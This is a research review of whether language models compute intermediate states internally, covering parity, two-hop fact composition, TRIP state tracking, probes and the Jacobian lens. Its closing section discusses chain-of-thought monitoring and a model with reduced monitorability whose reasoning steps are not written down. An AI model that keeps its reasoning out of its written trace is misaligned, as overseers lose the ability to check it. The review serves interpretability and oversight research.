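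Computing parity from a count of the ones generalizes poorly. In training, each bit had a 50% chance of being 1, so a string of 100 bits almost never contained 90 ones. When the researchers changed that probability at test time, accuracy fell, especially for counts that had been rare in training. Accuracy also dropped sharply on longer strings. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, kept perfect accuracy in both tests. So did a transformer trained to write out each state and to attend mainly to recent states.

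In the main experiments, the labels gave the state after every input, so the parity models were trained on the running totals. They also did not have to find a hidden subset of bits, because every bit counted. These two differences help to explain how they could learn strings of 100 bits when the model that Wies and colleagues trained on final answers failed at 32.

Liu and colleagues also trained models on shuffles of five objects with each state labeled only with a certain probability. As labels became sparser, transformers sometimes failed to find a good solution, while the LSTM was unaffected. The researchers do not explain this in detail, but parity suggests an explanation. When every state is labeled, a model can learn the result of one shuffle, then two, then four. When only 2% of states are labeled, just 4% of sequences have a label on either of the first two states. Most labels then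 depend on dozens of shuffles, and handling some of them correctly does little good if the rest are wrong. An LSTM applies the same rule at every step, so a label on a late state also trains the rule for early steps.

Transformers had much less trouble with labels that reveal only part of the state, as long as every step had a label. In a corridor with nine positions, transformers trained only on whether the walker was at a wall predicted this with 100% accuracy. Those predictions require information equivalent to the walker's position, for which the models had no label. Frequent feedback on consequences of the state was enough here, much as legal moves were enough in Othello.

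### Joining two facts without writing the link

The same questions arise for facts stated in ordinary language. To answer "Who is the spouse of the singer of *Imagine*?", a person would first think of John Lennon and then of Yoko Ono. Researchers call this a two-hop question and Lennon the bridge entity. If a language model has to answer immediately, it can reach "Yoko Ono" by retrieving Lennon internally, or because texts about *Imagine* often mention her.

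One way to rule out the second route is to exclude questions whose first and last entities might have appeared together in training, as Yang, Kassner and colleagues did in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* Their example is the question of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model that has often seen "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" together might answer correctly without working out the year.

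Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, took the stricter approach of inventing the facts, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city named Showing. They created 693 such chains and fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on every individual fact. For 450 of the chains, they also trained the models on the two-hop question, both with the reasoning written out and with the answer alone. They held out the two-hop questions about the other 243 chains for testing.

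The models recalled the individual facts perfectly. They usually answered the test questions correctly when they could write out the link, but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. For the two models whose loss the researchers could measure, the loss was about the same on the right answers as on answers shuffled between questions. Training on hundreds of examples with only final answers had not taught the models to combine facts in general, even though they could recall the facts.

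One possible cause is the order in which the layers store the facts. If Russ's marriage is stored in layer 20 and Hay's birthplace in layer 10, the model identifies Hay too late to look up the city. But if the storage order were random, about half of the chains would be in the right order and accuracy should be around 50%. Balesni and colleagues also tried to force the right order by training only layers 0 to 12 on the marriages and only layers 12 to 24 on the birthplaces, but the loss remained close to chance.

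They next tried intermediate supervision on the hidden representation itself. Let *h* be the vector in layer 10 at the last word that describes the bridge entity, such as "spouse" in "Russ's spouse". One version of the extra loss was

L_aux = CE(e₂, W_U · RMSNorm(h)),

where CE is the cross-entropy, e₂ is the bridge entity ("Hay"), W_U is the model's own output layer and RMSNorm is the rescaling step before it. This rewards the model for having "Hay" readable at that point. It did not enable the models to combine the facts either. Labels for the middle step had made parity learnable, but there the model wrote each result down and then read it as new input.

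Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, provide evidence that this difference matters. They tested questions whose bridge entity did not appear in any two-hop training example. A standard transformer and a looped transformer both answered almost none of them correctly, even though the looped transformer passes the input through the same layers twice, so every stored fact is available for the second step. They then built three variants of the looped model that feed the bridge entity into the second pass as a token embedding, the same form it would have if it were written in the question. When trained on the answer alone, two of the three variants answered almost all of the questions correctly.

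This suggests that a model that has learned where Hay was born from sentences containing the word "Hay" may not retrieve that fact from the vector it computes internally for Russ's spouse. Consistent with this, *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) finds that training needs to include matching queries, which would explain why facts learned one at a time do not readily transfer to multi-step questions. The failure of one extra loss on one layer does not rule out other forms of intermediate supervision. In *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026), training on labels for intermediate "thinking states" brought two-hop accuracy close to that of written reasoning.

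Balesni and colleagues also found that models could combine two invented facts without writing the link when both facts appeared in the same training document or the same prompt. Models also succeeded when only one fact was invented. For example, after learning that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a model could often name the creator of Kevin's favourite programming language. The researchers therefore warn against drawing general conclusions from invented facts alone, since fine-tuning may store them differently from facts that appeared in many contexts during pretraining.

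### Longer training and larger models

A flat score may also mean that training stopped too early. In *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a three-layer transformer on prompts that contained the two statements needed for the answer and some distracting ones. For a long time the model chose at random between the possible conclusions. Its accuracy then jumped to 100%, once it had learned to ignore the distracting statements.

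When the facts are stored in the parameters, the change can take much longer. *Grokking in the Wild* (2025) trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch for up to about 300,000 steps to look for grokking, a jump in accuracy on new cases long after a model has learned its training examples. The researchers added data to raise the proportion of multi-step examples relative to individual facts, which earlier work had linked to the jump. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) likewise concludes that models can learn to combine facts without writing the steps, but only with a great deal of training data.

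The fine-tuned models that failed on Russ and Hay might therefore have succeeded with many more examples or steps. Their test loss showed no sign of this, but the loss on parity also shows no sign of progress before accuracy jumps. A probe for the bridge entity during training could show whether anything was changing. However, more training can also lower accuracy. When Zhang and Chen trained their looped models on every token instead of only the answer, accuracy on the two-hop questions rose and then fell, even though the models still recalled both facts.

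General pretraining can also produce some of this ability, though it may take a lot of text. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with eight billion parameters, pretrained on one trillion tokens. Each prompt contained three statements of a person's birth year, three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, and a question that required one statement of each kind. The transformers scored about 50%, compared with 33.3% for random guessing, and most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text came first. Changing the wording or the answer format made little difference.

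Larger commercial models had already done considerably better on other two-hop tests. Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (January 2026) tested models on questions that combine real facts in unusual ways, such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. Few texts are likely to mention Tesla's age and radon together. Always giving the most common answer would score below 5%.

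| Model | Two-hop | Three-hop |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4, with filler | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 60% | 34% |

The filler was a count from 1 to 300 after the question. It contains no information about the answer. It gives the model more positions at which to compute in parallel but adds no layers, so it cannot lengthen the sequence of steps from one layer to the next. Repeating the question had a similar effect. On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance.

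The Gemini scores are less certain than the others. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns off its written reasoning, so Greenblatt started the answer for it and counted any response that returned reasoning as wrong. There is a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned without returning the reasoning. Scores also depended on the choice of facts. On a set of better-known facts, Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini's fell to 53%.

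These results are good evidence that some large models work out an unstated middle value, since it is hard to see how else they could connect Tesla with radon so often. The test measured only answers, so it does not show where in the network the value 86 appears or in what form. The models were also pretrained extensively on real facts, so these results do not contradict the failures on invented facts.

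### Finding the right value and using it badly

Even when a model retrieves the bridge entity, it may still give the wrong answer. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier studies in which the model had the correct bridge entity but its higher layers often did not use it. Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues (2024) reproduced this problem in *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?*, using a setting where they could separate finding a value from using it.

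In their simplest task, the model is given a set of points generated by a linear rule, y = z·x, and has to predict *y* for a new *x*. The weights *z* change from one set to the next. A person would estimate *z* from the points and then apply the rule. An ordinary transformer can instead compare the new point directly with the old ones and base its answer on the most similar. To prevent this, the researchers built a second model in which one part had to summarise all the points in a short vector, and a separate part had to predict *y* from that vector and the new *x*. The training loss covered only the prediction.

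A linear probe could accurately read *z* from the short vector, even though *z* had never been a label. Training on the end task had therefore led the model to learn the intended intermediate value, partly because its design left few alternatives. Yet this model predicted no better than the ordinary transformer. Both did well on inputs like those in training but much worse when the new *x* came from a range three times as wide.

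The researchers then added a loss for *z*. This brought almost no improvement, which suggests that the estimate of *z* was not the problem. Replacing the prediction part with the true rule, which multiplies the estimated *z* by *x*, made the predictions much more accurate in the wider range. The model had learned the right value, but its way of using it was approximate and worked only near the training data. The same replacement helped on most of the other tasks where the researchers knew the rule. The exception was a nonlinear task in which *z* was the weights of a small neural network, probably because those weights were too hard to estimate from the points.

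When the researchers altered the short vector to represent a different *z*, the model's predictions changed to match the new value. They ran the same kind of search on the ordinary transformer but found no part of its hidden representation that they could change with the same result.

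## What the results mean for the transparency of model reasoning

Storks and colleagues wanted a system whose right answers a person could check against its reasons. If models form intermediate states only when developers train them on labels for those states, most models cannot meet this standard. A model trained without those labels might correctly choose Story A, but nothing in it would correspond to the telephone having lost power, so nobody could confirm that it chose the story for that reason.

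On a strong interpretation of the results, the model picked Story A without ever working out that the telephone was dead, so this could not have been its reason. On a weak interpretation, the model did work this out, but in a form that nobody has decoded. The difference matters because a tool for reading hidden representations can only find states that exist. If the state is missing, developers have to train the model to compute it or get the model to write it down.

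Fine-tuned models failed to silently combine the invented facts about Russ and Hay, which favours the strong reading for that task. Othello-GPT favours the weak reading, since editing its internal board changes its moves. For TRIP the question is open, because nobody seems to have probed the plain RoBERTa. A model may also base its answer on something a person would not expect, such as the tag that CodeLlama-13B uses for removed objects.

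### Training the states

The most direct remedy is to train models on labels for intermediate states. *Coalescing Global and Local Information for Procedural Text Understanding* (Ma, Ilievski and colleagues, 2022) trained a system called CGLI on TRIP's labels for stories, conflicts and states. *Breakpoint Transformers for Modeling and Tracking Intermediate Beliefs* (2022) describes a system that can answer questions about the state after any sentence. *From Heuristic to Analytic* adapted CGLI into FCGLI, which reads both stories together, and FCGLI-HAR, which also makes its predictions in a fixed order.

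The table gives their test scores as percentages, next to those of the 2021 RoBERTa system. The last column is verifiability divided by accuracy, or the share of correct answers that also had the correct conflict and states.

| System | Accuracy | Consistency | Verifiability | Right answers with the whole chain right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (2021) | 72.9 | 19.1 | 9.1 | 12 |
| CGLI | 94.1 | 77.3 | 28.0 | 30 |
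| Breakpoint Transformer | 80.6 | 53.8 | 32.4 | 40 |
| FCGLI | 93.7 | 66.2 | 33.8 | 36 |
| FCGLI-HAR | 94.3 | 75.4 | 41.1 | 44 |

CGLI starts from the same pretrained RoBERTa as the 2021 system but processes the whole story at once. For each object and sentence, its input is the object's name and the full text, with every word marked as coming from an earlier sentence, the current one or a later one. Its vector for the telephone in sentence 5 can therefore reflect the unplugging in sentence 2.

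CGLI also differs from the 2021 detector in that it scores every pair of sentences and picks one pair as the conflict. The 2021 detector classified each sentence separately, and Ma and colleagues found that it flagged more or fewer than two sentences in 47.6% of the test examples, so it automatically failed the consistency metric on those. Its consistency on the remaining examples was about 36%. Part of the jump from 19.1% to 77.3% therefore probably comes from CGLI's output format rather than a better understanding of the stories.

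The Breakpoint Transformer places a marker after each sentence. A T5 encoder with 220 million parameters reads the story once, and the vector at marker *j*, written *b_j*, has to capture what is true at that point. The same encoder turns a statement such as "the radio is powered" into a second vector, *c*. A classifier then computes

softmax(*b_j*ᵀ *M c* + *a*),

where *M* and *a* are learned, to give probabilities for "true", "false" and "unknown". In one TRIP story, Tom's radio breaks and he then turns it on. The correct label for "radio is powered" is false after the first of these sentences, and the label for "radio was powered" is true after the second.

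This formula is close to the one Li and colleagues used to probe for the contents of beakers, but here training also changes the encoder. The Breakpoint Transformer chose the right story less often than CGLI, but when it got both the story and the conflict right, its states were right about 60% of the time, compared with 36% for CGLI.

FCGLI-HAR takes its name from heuristic-analytic reasoning, a theory that people often decide quickly and then justify the decision more slowly. It works in three steps:

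1. It chooses the more plausible story and deletes that story from its input.
2. It picks the conflicting pair of sentences in the other story and deletes the remaining sentences.
3. It predicts the physical states in the two sentences that are left.

FCGLI-HAR scored 9.2 points higher than FCGLI on consistency and 7.3 points higher on verifiability, with almost no change in accuracy. CGLI was already slightly more consistent than FCGLI-HAR, so the clearest gain over earlier systems is in the physical states.

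Some of that gain may come from a change to the labels. For both FCGLI and FCGLI-HAR, the researchers kept only the training labels for states that caused a conflict. An unplugged telephone would be labeled "no power" if it later rang, but not if it stayed silent. Predicting fewer irrelevant states helps verifiability, but a head trained this way learns to predict states that cause a conflict, which is a narrower skill than tracking the telephone's state.

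Even FCGLI-HAR failed to produce a fully correct chain for 56% of its right answers. Some such failures are minor. In one story, John forgets his notebook at home and then takes it out of his bag. CGLI labelled the notebook "picked up" instead of the correct "taken out of container", a distinction that depends on where the notebook was before.

Nobody seems to have published TRIP scores for models released in 2025 or 2026, so the table shows what fairly small models could do with intermediate supervision a few years ago. Current models might score very differently.

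### Whether a trained state explains the answer

A correct state may only accompany the answer. In CGLI, the story, conflict and state heads all read the same sentence vectors, *x*₁ to *x_n*, but none receives another's output. The story head, for example, computes

softmax(*W* · mean(*x*₁, …, *x_n*)).

Changing the state head's output from "no power" to "power" could not change the choice of story. The heads may still draw on the same information in the shared vectors, but the scores do not show this.

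The 2021 system tied its answer more closely to its reason, because it computed the story choice directly from the conflict outputs. Because of this link, adding the story loss during training sharply reduced verifiability. CGLI trains on all the losses together and avoids much of this problem by giving the story choice its own output layer. Its higher scores therefore came partly from a design in which the conflict outputs no longer determine the answer.

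One of CGLI's errors shows how a wrong reason can look convincing. In the story, Ann puts her pants on and then irons them, which conflicts because she is still wearing them. CGLI found the conflict between these two sentences, but predicted that the pants were not wet after the first and had to be wet before the second. These states do contradict each other, so they could pass for an explanation, but TRIP's labels mark wetness as irrelevant here.

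The Breakpoint Transformer has a similar gap between its states and its answers. Its developers acknowledge that the causal relation between the two is unclear, and that the model's answers may contradict the states it predicts. When trained to answer questions about family relations in stories where each sentence adds a relative, it was 99.8% accurate, the same as a T5 model trained only to answer the questions. On longer stories, it scored 74.8% and the T5 model scored 75.1%, so good answers evidently did not require training on the states.

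That result does not hold for every task. Training BART to describe the beakers did improve the instructions it generated next, so researchers have to measure the effect of state training on the task itself.

The trained states also became much less reliable outside the conditions of training, which makes them a weaker check on answers about unfamiliar stories. On family stories of the lengths used in training, the best Breakpoint model judged 95.7% of statements correctly, and its judgments violated at least one logical constraint in 25.9% of the stories. For example, a model might accept that Derrick is Lisa's father and that Qiana is Derrick's wife but reject the statement that Qiana is Lisa's mother, which the puzzle's rules imply. On a harder test that included longer stories, the same model judged 69.2% of statements correctly and violated a constraint in 97.6% of the stories.

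FCGLI-HAR chooses the story and deletes most of the text before it predicts that the telephone has no power, so this prediction cannot have caused the choice. Its justification could still help a person catch mistakes if wrong choices led to visibly bad justifications. The published scores don't show whether they do, because consistency and verifiability give credit only when the choice of story is right. A simple test would be to pass the plausible story to steps 2 and 3 and check whether the system reports a conflict just as confidently. The researchers note that the system cannot go back and correct an earlier decision.

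The researchers also applied the same order to two language models by prompting, with four worked examples and no fine-tuning. Verifiability for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, rose from 7.1% with separate prompts to 23.9%. For LLaMA-65B, tested on a simpler subset of TRIP, it rose from 14.8% to 35.2%, but accuracy fell from 70.4% to 55.6%. The researchers attributed the drop to the long prompts, and found that accuracy did not fall when they split the task into shorter prompts. They argued that lower accuracy is not necessarily a problem if the correct answers that were lost had no proper support. But a system that chooses the right story only slightly more often than chance is of little use, even if it justifies its correct choices well.

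LLaMA also attended more to the conflicting sentences while producing the states. The ratio of its average attention on those sentences to that on the others rose from 1.23 to 1.95, which the researchers call more faithful attention. This is evidence about how the model produced the justification, but it does not show why the model had chosen the story.

A researcher could test whether trained states are both correct and used by having the system choose the story from the predicted states alone. The researcher would then score the states on new stories and change them one at a time to see whether the choice changes accordingly. The system would have to pass on the states as plain values such as "true" or "false", because raw scores can carry other information about the sentence. This design may reduce accuracy, since the 2021 conflict detector did poorly when it received only the state scores.

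### Reading the states in words

To train a probe, a researcher must decide in advance what to look for and label examples of it. Newer tools are meant to turn a hidden vector into words without such labels. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduced one such tool, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It lists the words that a vector makes a model more likely to produce, immediately or later in the text. They tested it mainly on Anthropic's Claude models.

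A Jacobian is a table of how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. For every layer ℓ, the researchers calculated the average Jacobian from that layer's vector to the final layer's vectors at the same position and later ones,

*J*_ℓ = E[∂*h*_final,t′ / ∂*h*_ℓ,t], with *t*′ ≥ *t*,

over 1,000 samples of ordinary text. To read a vector *h*, they multiply it by this matrix and apply the model's usual output layer:

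softmax(*W_U* · norm(*J*_ℓ *h*)).

The averaging is meant to separate what the model could put into words in general from how it uses the vector in one text. The logit lens, an older tool, skips the matrix *J*_ℓ and applies the output layer directly, which works less well in earlier layers.

Given the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8". In the middle layers, the lens lists "spider", although the word appears in neither the text nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions and left the rest of the vector unchanged, the answer changed to "6".

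They repeated this on 50 two-step questions, replacing the unstated middle step with a random alternative from the same category. The model's top answer changed to match the new step in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the middle step worked in earlier layers than swapping the answer did, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that the "spider" direction didn't just contain some of the answer "8". When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at the top of its list in successively later layers.

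These results are strong evidence for the weak reading in large pretrained models, at least on questions of this kind. They also strengthen the case against relying on probes alone, because most of the direction that the probe found had little direct effect on the answer. For 90 two-step questions, the researchers built a probe direction for the middle step and split it into two parts. The part that the Jacobian lens could express in words made up only about 10% to 15% of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the rest changed the answer in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the researchers prevented the swap from altering the verbal part in later layers.

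A word in the readout does not prove that the model is using it for the current task. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read eight passages in various languages, and the researchers swapped the language in its hidden vectors, for example from Spanish to French. When they then asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But the model still wrote Spanish when asked to continue the passage, and it still noticed a French sentence inserted into the Spanish text. The language's name appeared in the readout about equally often in all these tasks.

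The inserted sentence is the closest of these cases to TRIP. A model may be able to detect that something is wrong with a story without using the state the lens shows. If so, reading "off" at the telephone would not explain why the model chose Story A, even if "off" were true.

A model can also use a state that does not appear in the readout. Sonnet 4.5 wrapped lines of text at about the right width, which requires counting characters, but the lens showed no numbers. When the researchers asked for the count, numbers appeared, and swapping them changed the answer. The same swap had no effect in the line-wrapping task.

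Gurnee and colleagues list several further limits:

- The lens mainly finds concepts that the model's vocabulary can express as a single token.
- It shows which concepts are present but not how they fit together. "Telephone", "lamp" and "off" would not reveal which device is off.
- Readouts from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and some later ones make no sense either.
- Some swaps work much better than others. In a test with countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps produced the intended answer, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength. Countries worked best and number words poorly.

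Gurnee and colleagues consider the lens useful for monitoring but not sufficient, since a well-practised behaviour might bypass the representations the lens can read. Other tools describe a hidden vector in full sentences. One of them trains a model to compress the vector into text and then reconstruct the vector from that text. The researchers say these tools can express relations that the lens misses, but require more resources and are more likely to describe content that is not in the vector.

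On TRIP, a convincing readout would have to pass the same tests as a probe. It should depend on whether unplugging the telephone was the last thing Ann did to it, and changing "off" to "on" should make the model classify the ringing as plausible without changing how it handles other conflicts.

### Having the model write the states

A model that writes out its reasoning before answering can use that text as input for the answer, which it can't do with a justification written after the decision. Writing the reasoning first often helps, as it did with the facts about Russ and Hay.

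Gurnee and colleagues found direct evidence that written steps replace some of the model's internal computation. At each position, across a range of layers, they removed the ten strongest directions found by their lens, except those for words the model was about to produce. Sonnet 4.5's scores on school mathematics problems fell much less when it wrote out its reasoning than when it answered immediately. The researchers suggest that the written steps store results the model would otherwise have to hold internally.

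A model's written steps may be wrong even when its answer is right. *World Models in Words* (2026) examined what seven vision-language models, which process both images and text, wrote about physical states and how they change. Depending on the model, 18% to 42% of correct answers came with a physically invalid account. The share was above 30% for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and between 35% and 42% for its smaller version, GPT-4o-mini.

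A false step can lead to a right answer by luck, so an invalid account does not prove that the model ignored what it wrote. Comparing the rates of invalid accounts for right and wrong answers would help. If the rates were similar, the accounts would be of little use as a check.

The study also sampled eight accounts for each question and used a separate checker to choose the best, which raised the share of valid accounts by 4 to 7 percentage points. This can give a person a better account to read, but it does not show that the chosen account describes how the model usually reaches its answer.

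Another test replaced the state a model had extracted from the image with the correct one. The results for the two strongest models were unexpected, and the researchers suggest that these models had learned to compensate for their own extraction errors. If so, supplying a correct state can interfere with how a model normally uses its own imperfect one.

A model can also compute something unrelated to the words it is writing. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. The copied sentence contained no sign of the calculation, but in the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven".

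Another experiment started the model's response with the option it had previously rejected in a choice between two outcomes. The word "BUT" then appeared strongly in the readout, yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for that option. The readout suggests an objection that is missing from the written argument, though it does not show what the objection was.

A researcher can check whether a model uses a written state by editing that state and letting the model continue. If the researcher changes "the telephone has no power" to "the telephone still has power", the model should accept that the telephone rings. If it still rejects the story, it may have ignored the edited sentence or detected the error from the original text. A stricter test would remove the story and make the model answer from its written states alone. Good performance would show that those states are sufficient for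 answering, but not that the model relies on them when the story is also available.

Developers also use written reasoning to monitor what their models are doing. OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called this a valuable but "fragile" safeguard, Gizmodo reports. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) describes the newly released GPT-6 Astra as the most capable model the company has broadly deployed. But Astra's model card reports a "substantial decrease" in the monitorability of the model's written reasoning compared with previous models, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

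Monitorability is, roughly, how well an observer can tell what a model is doing from its written reasoning. It can fall because the reasoning is shorter, harder to understand or less closely tied to the model's behaviour. Astra scored significantly lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most output lengths, so writing less probably does not explain the whole decrease. The scores do not show how much of the decrease comes from wording that observers cannot follow and how much from steps that the model never writes down.

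Forkast, a news site, reports that Astra uses "recurrent depth", which leaves less legible traces of its reasoning. If that is right, Astra may resemble a looped transformer, which can run more steps before it writes the next word. Researchers would then have to look for those steps in its hidden representations, because a longer written explanation might not reveal them.
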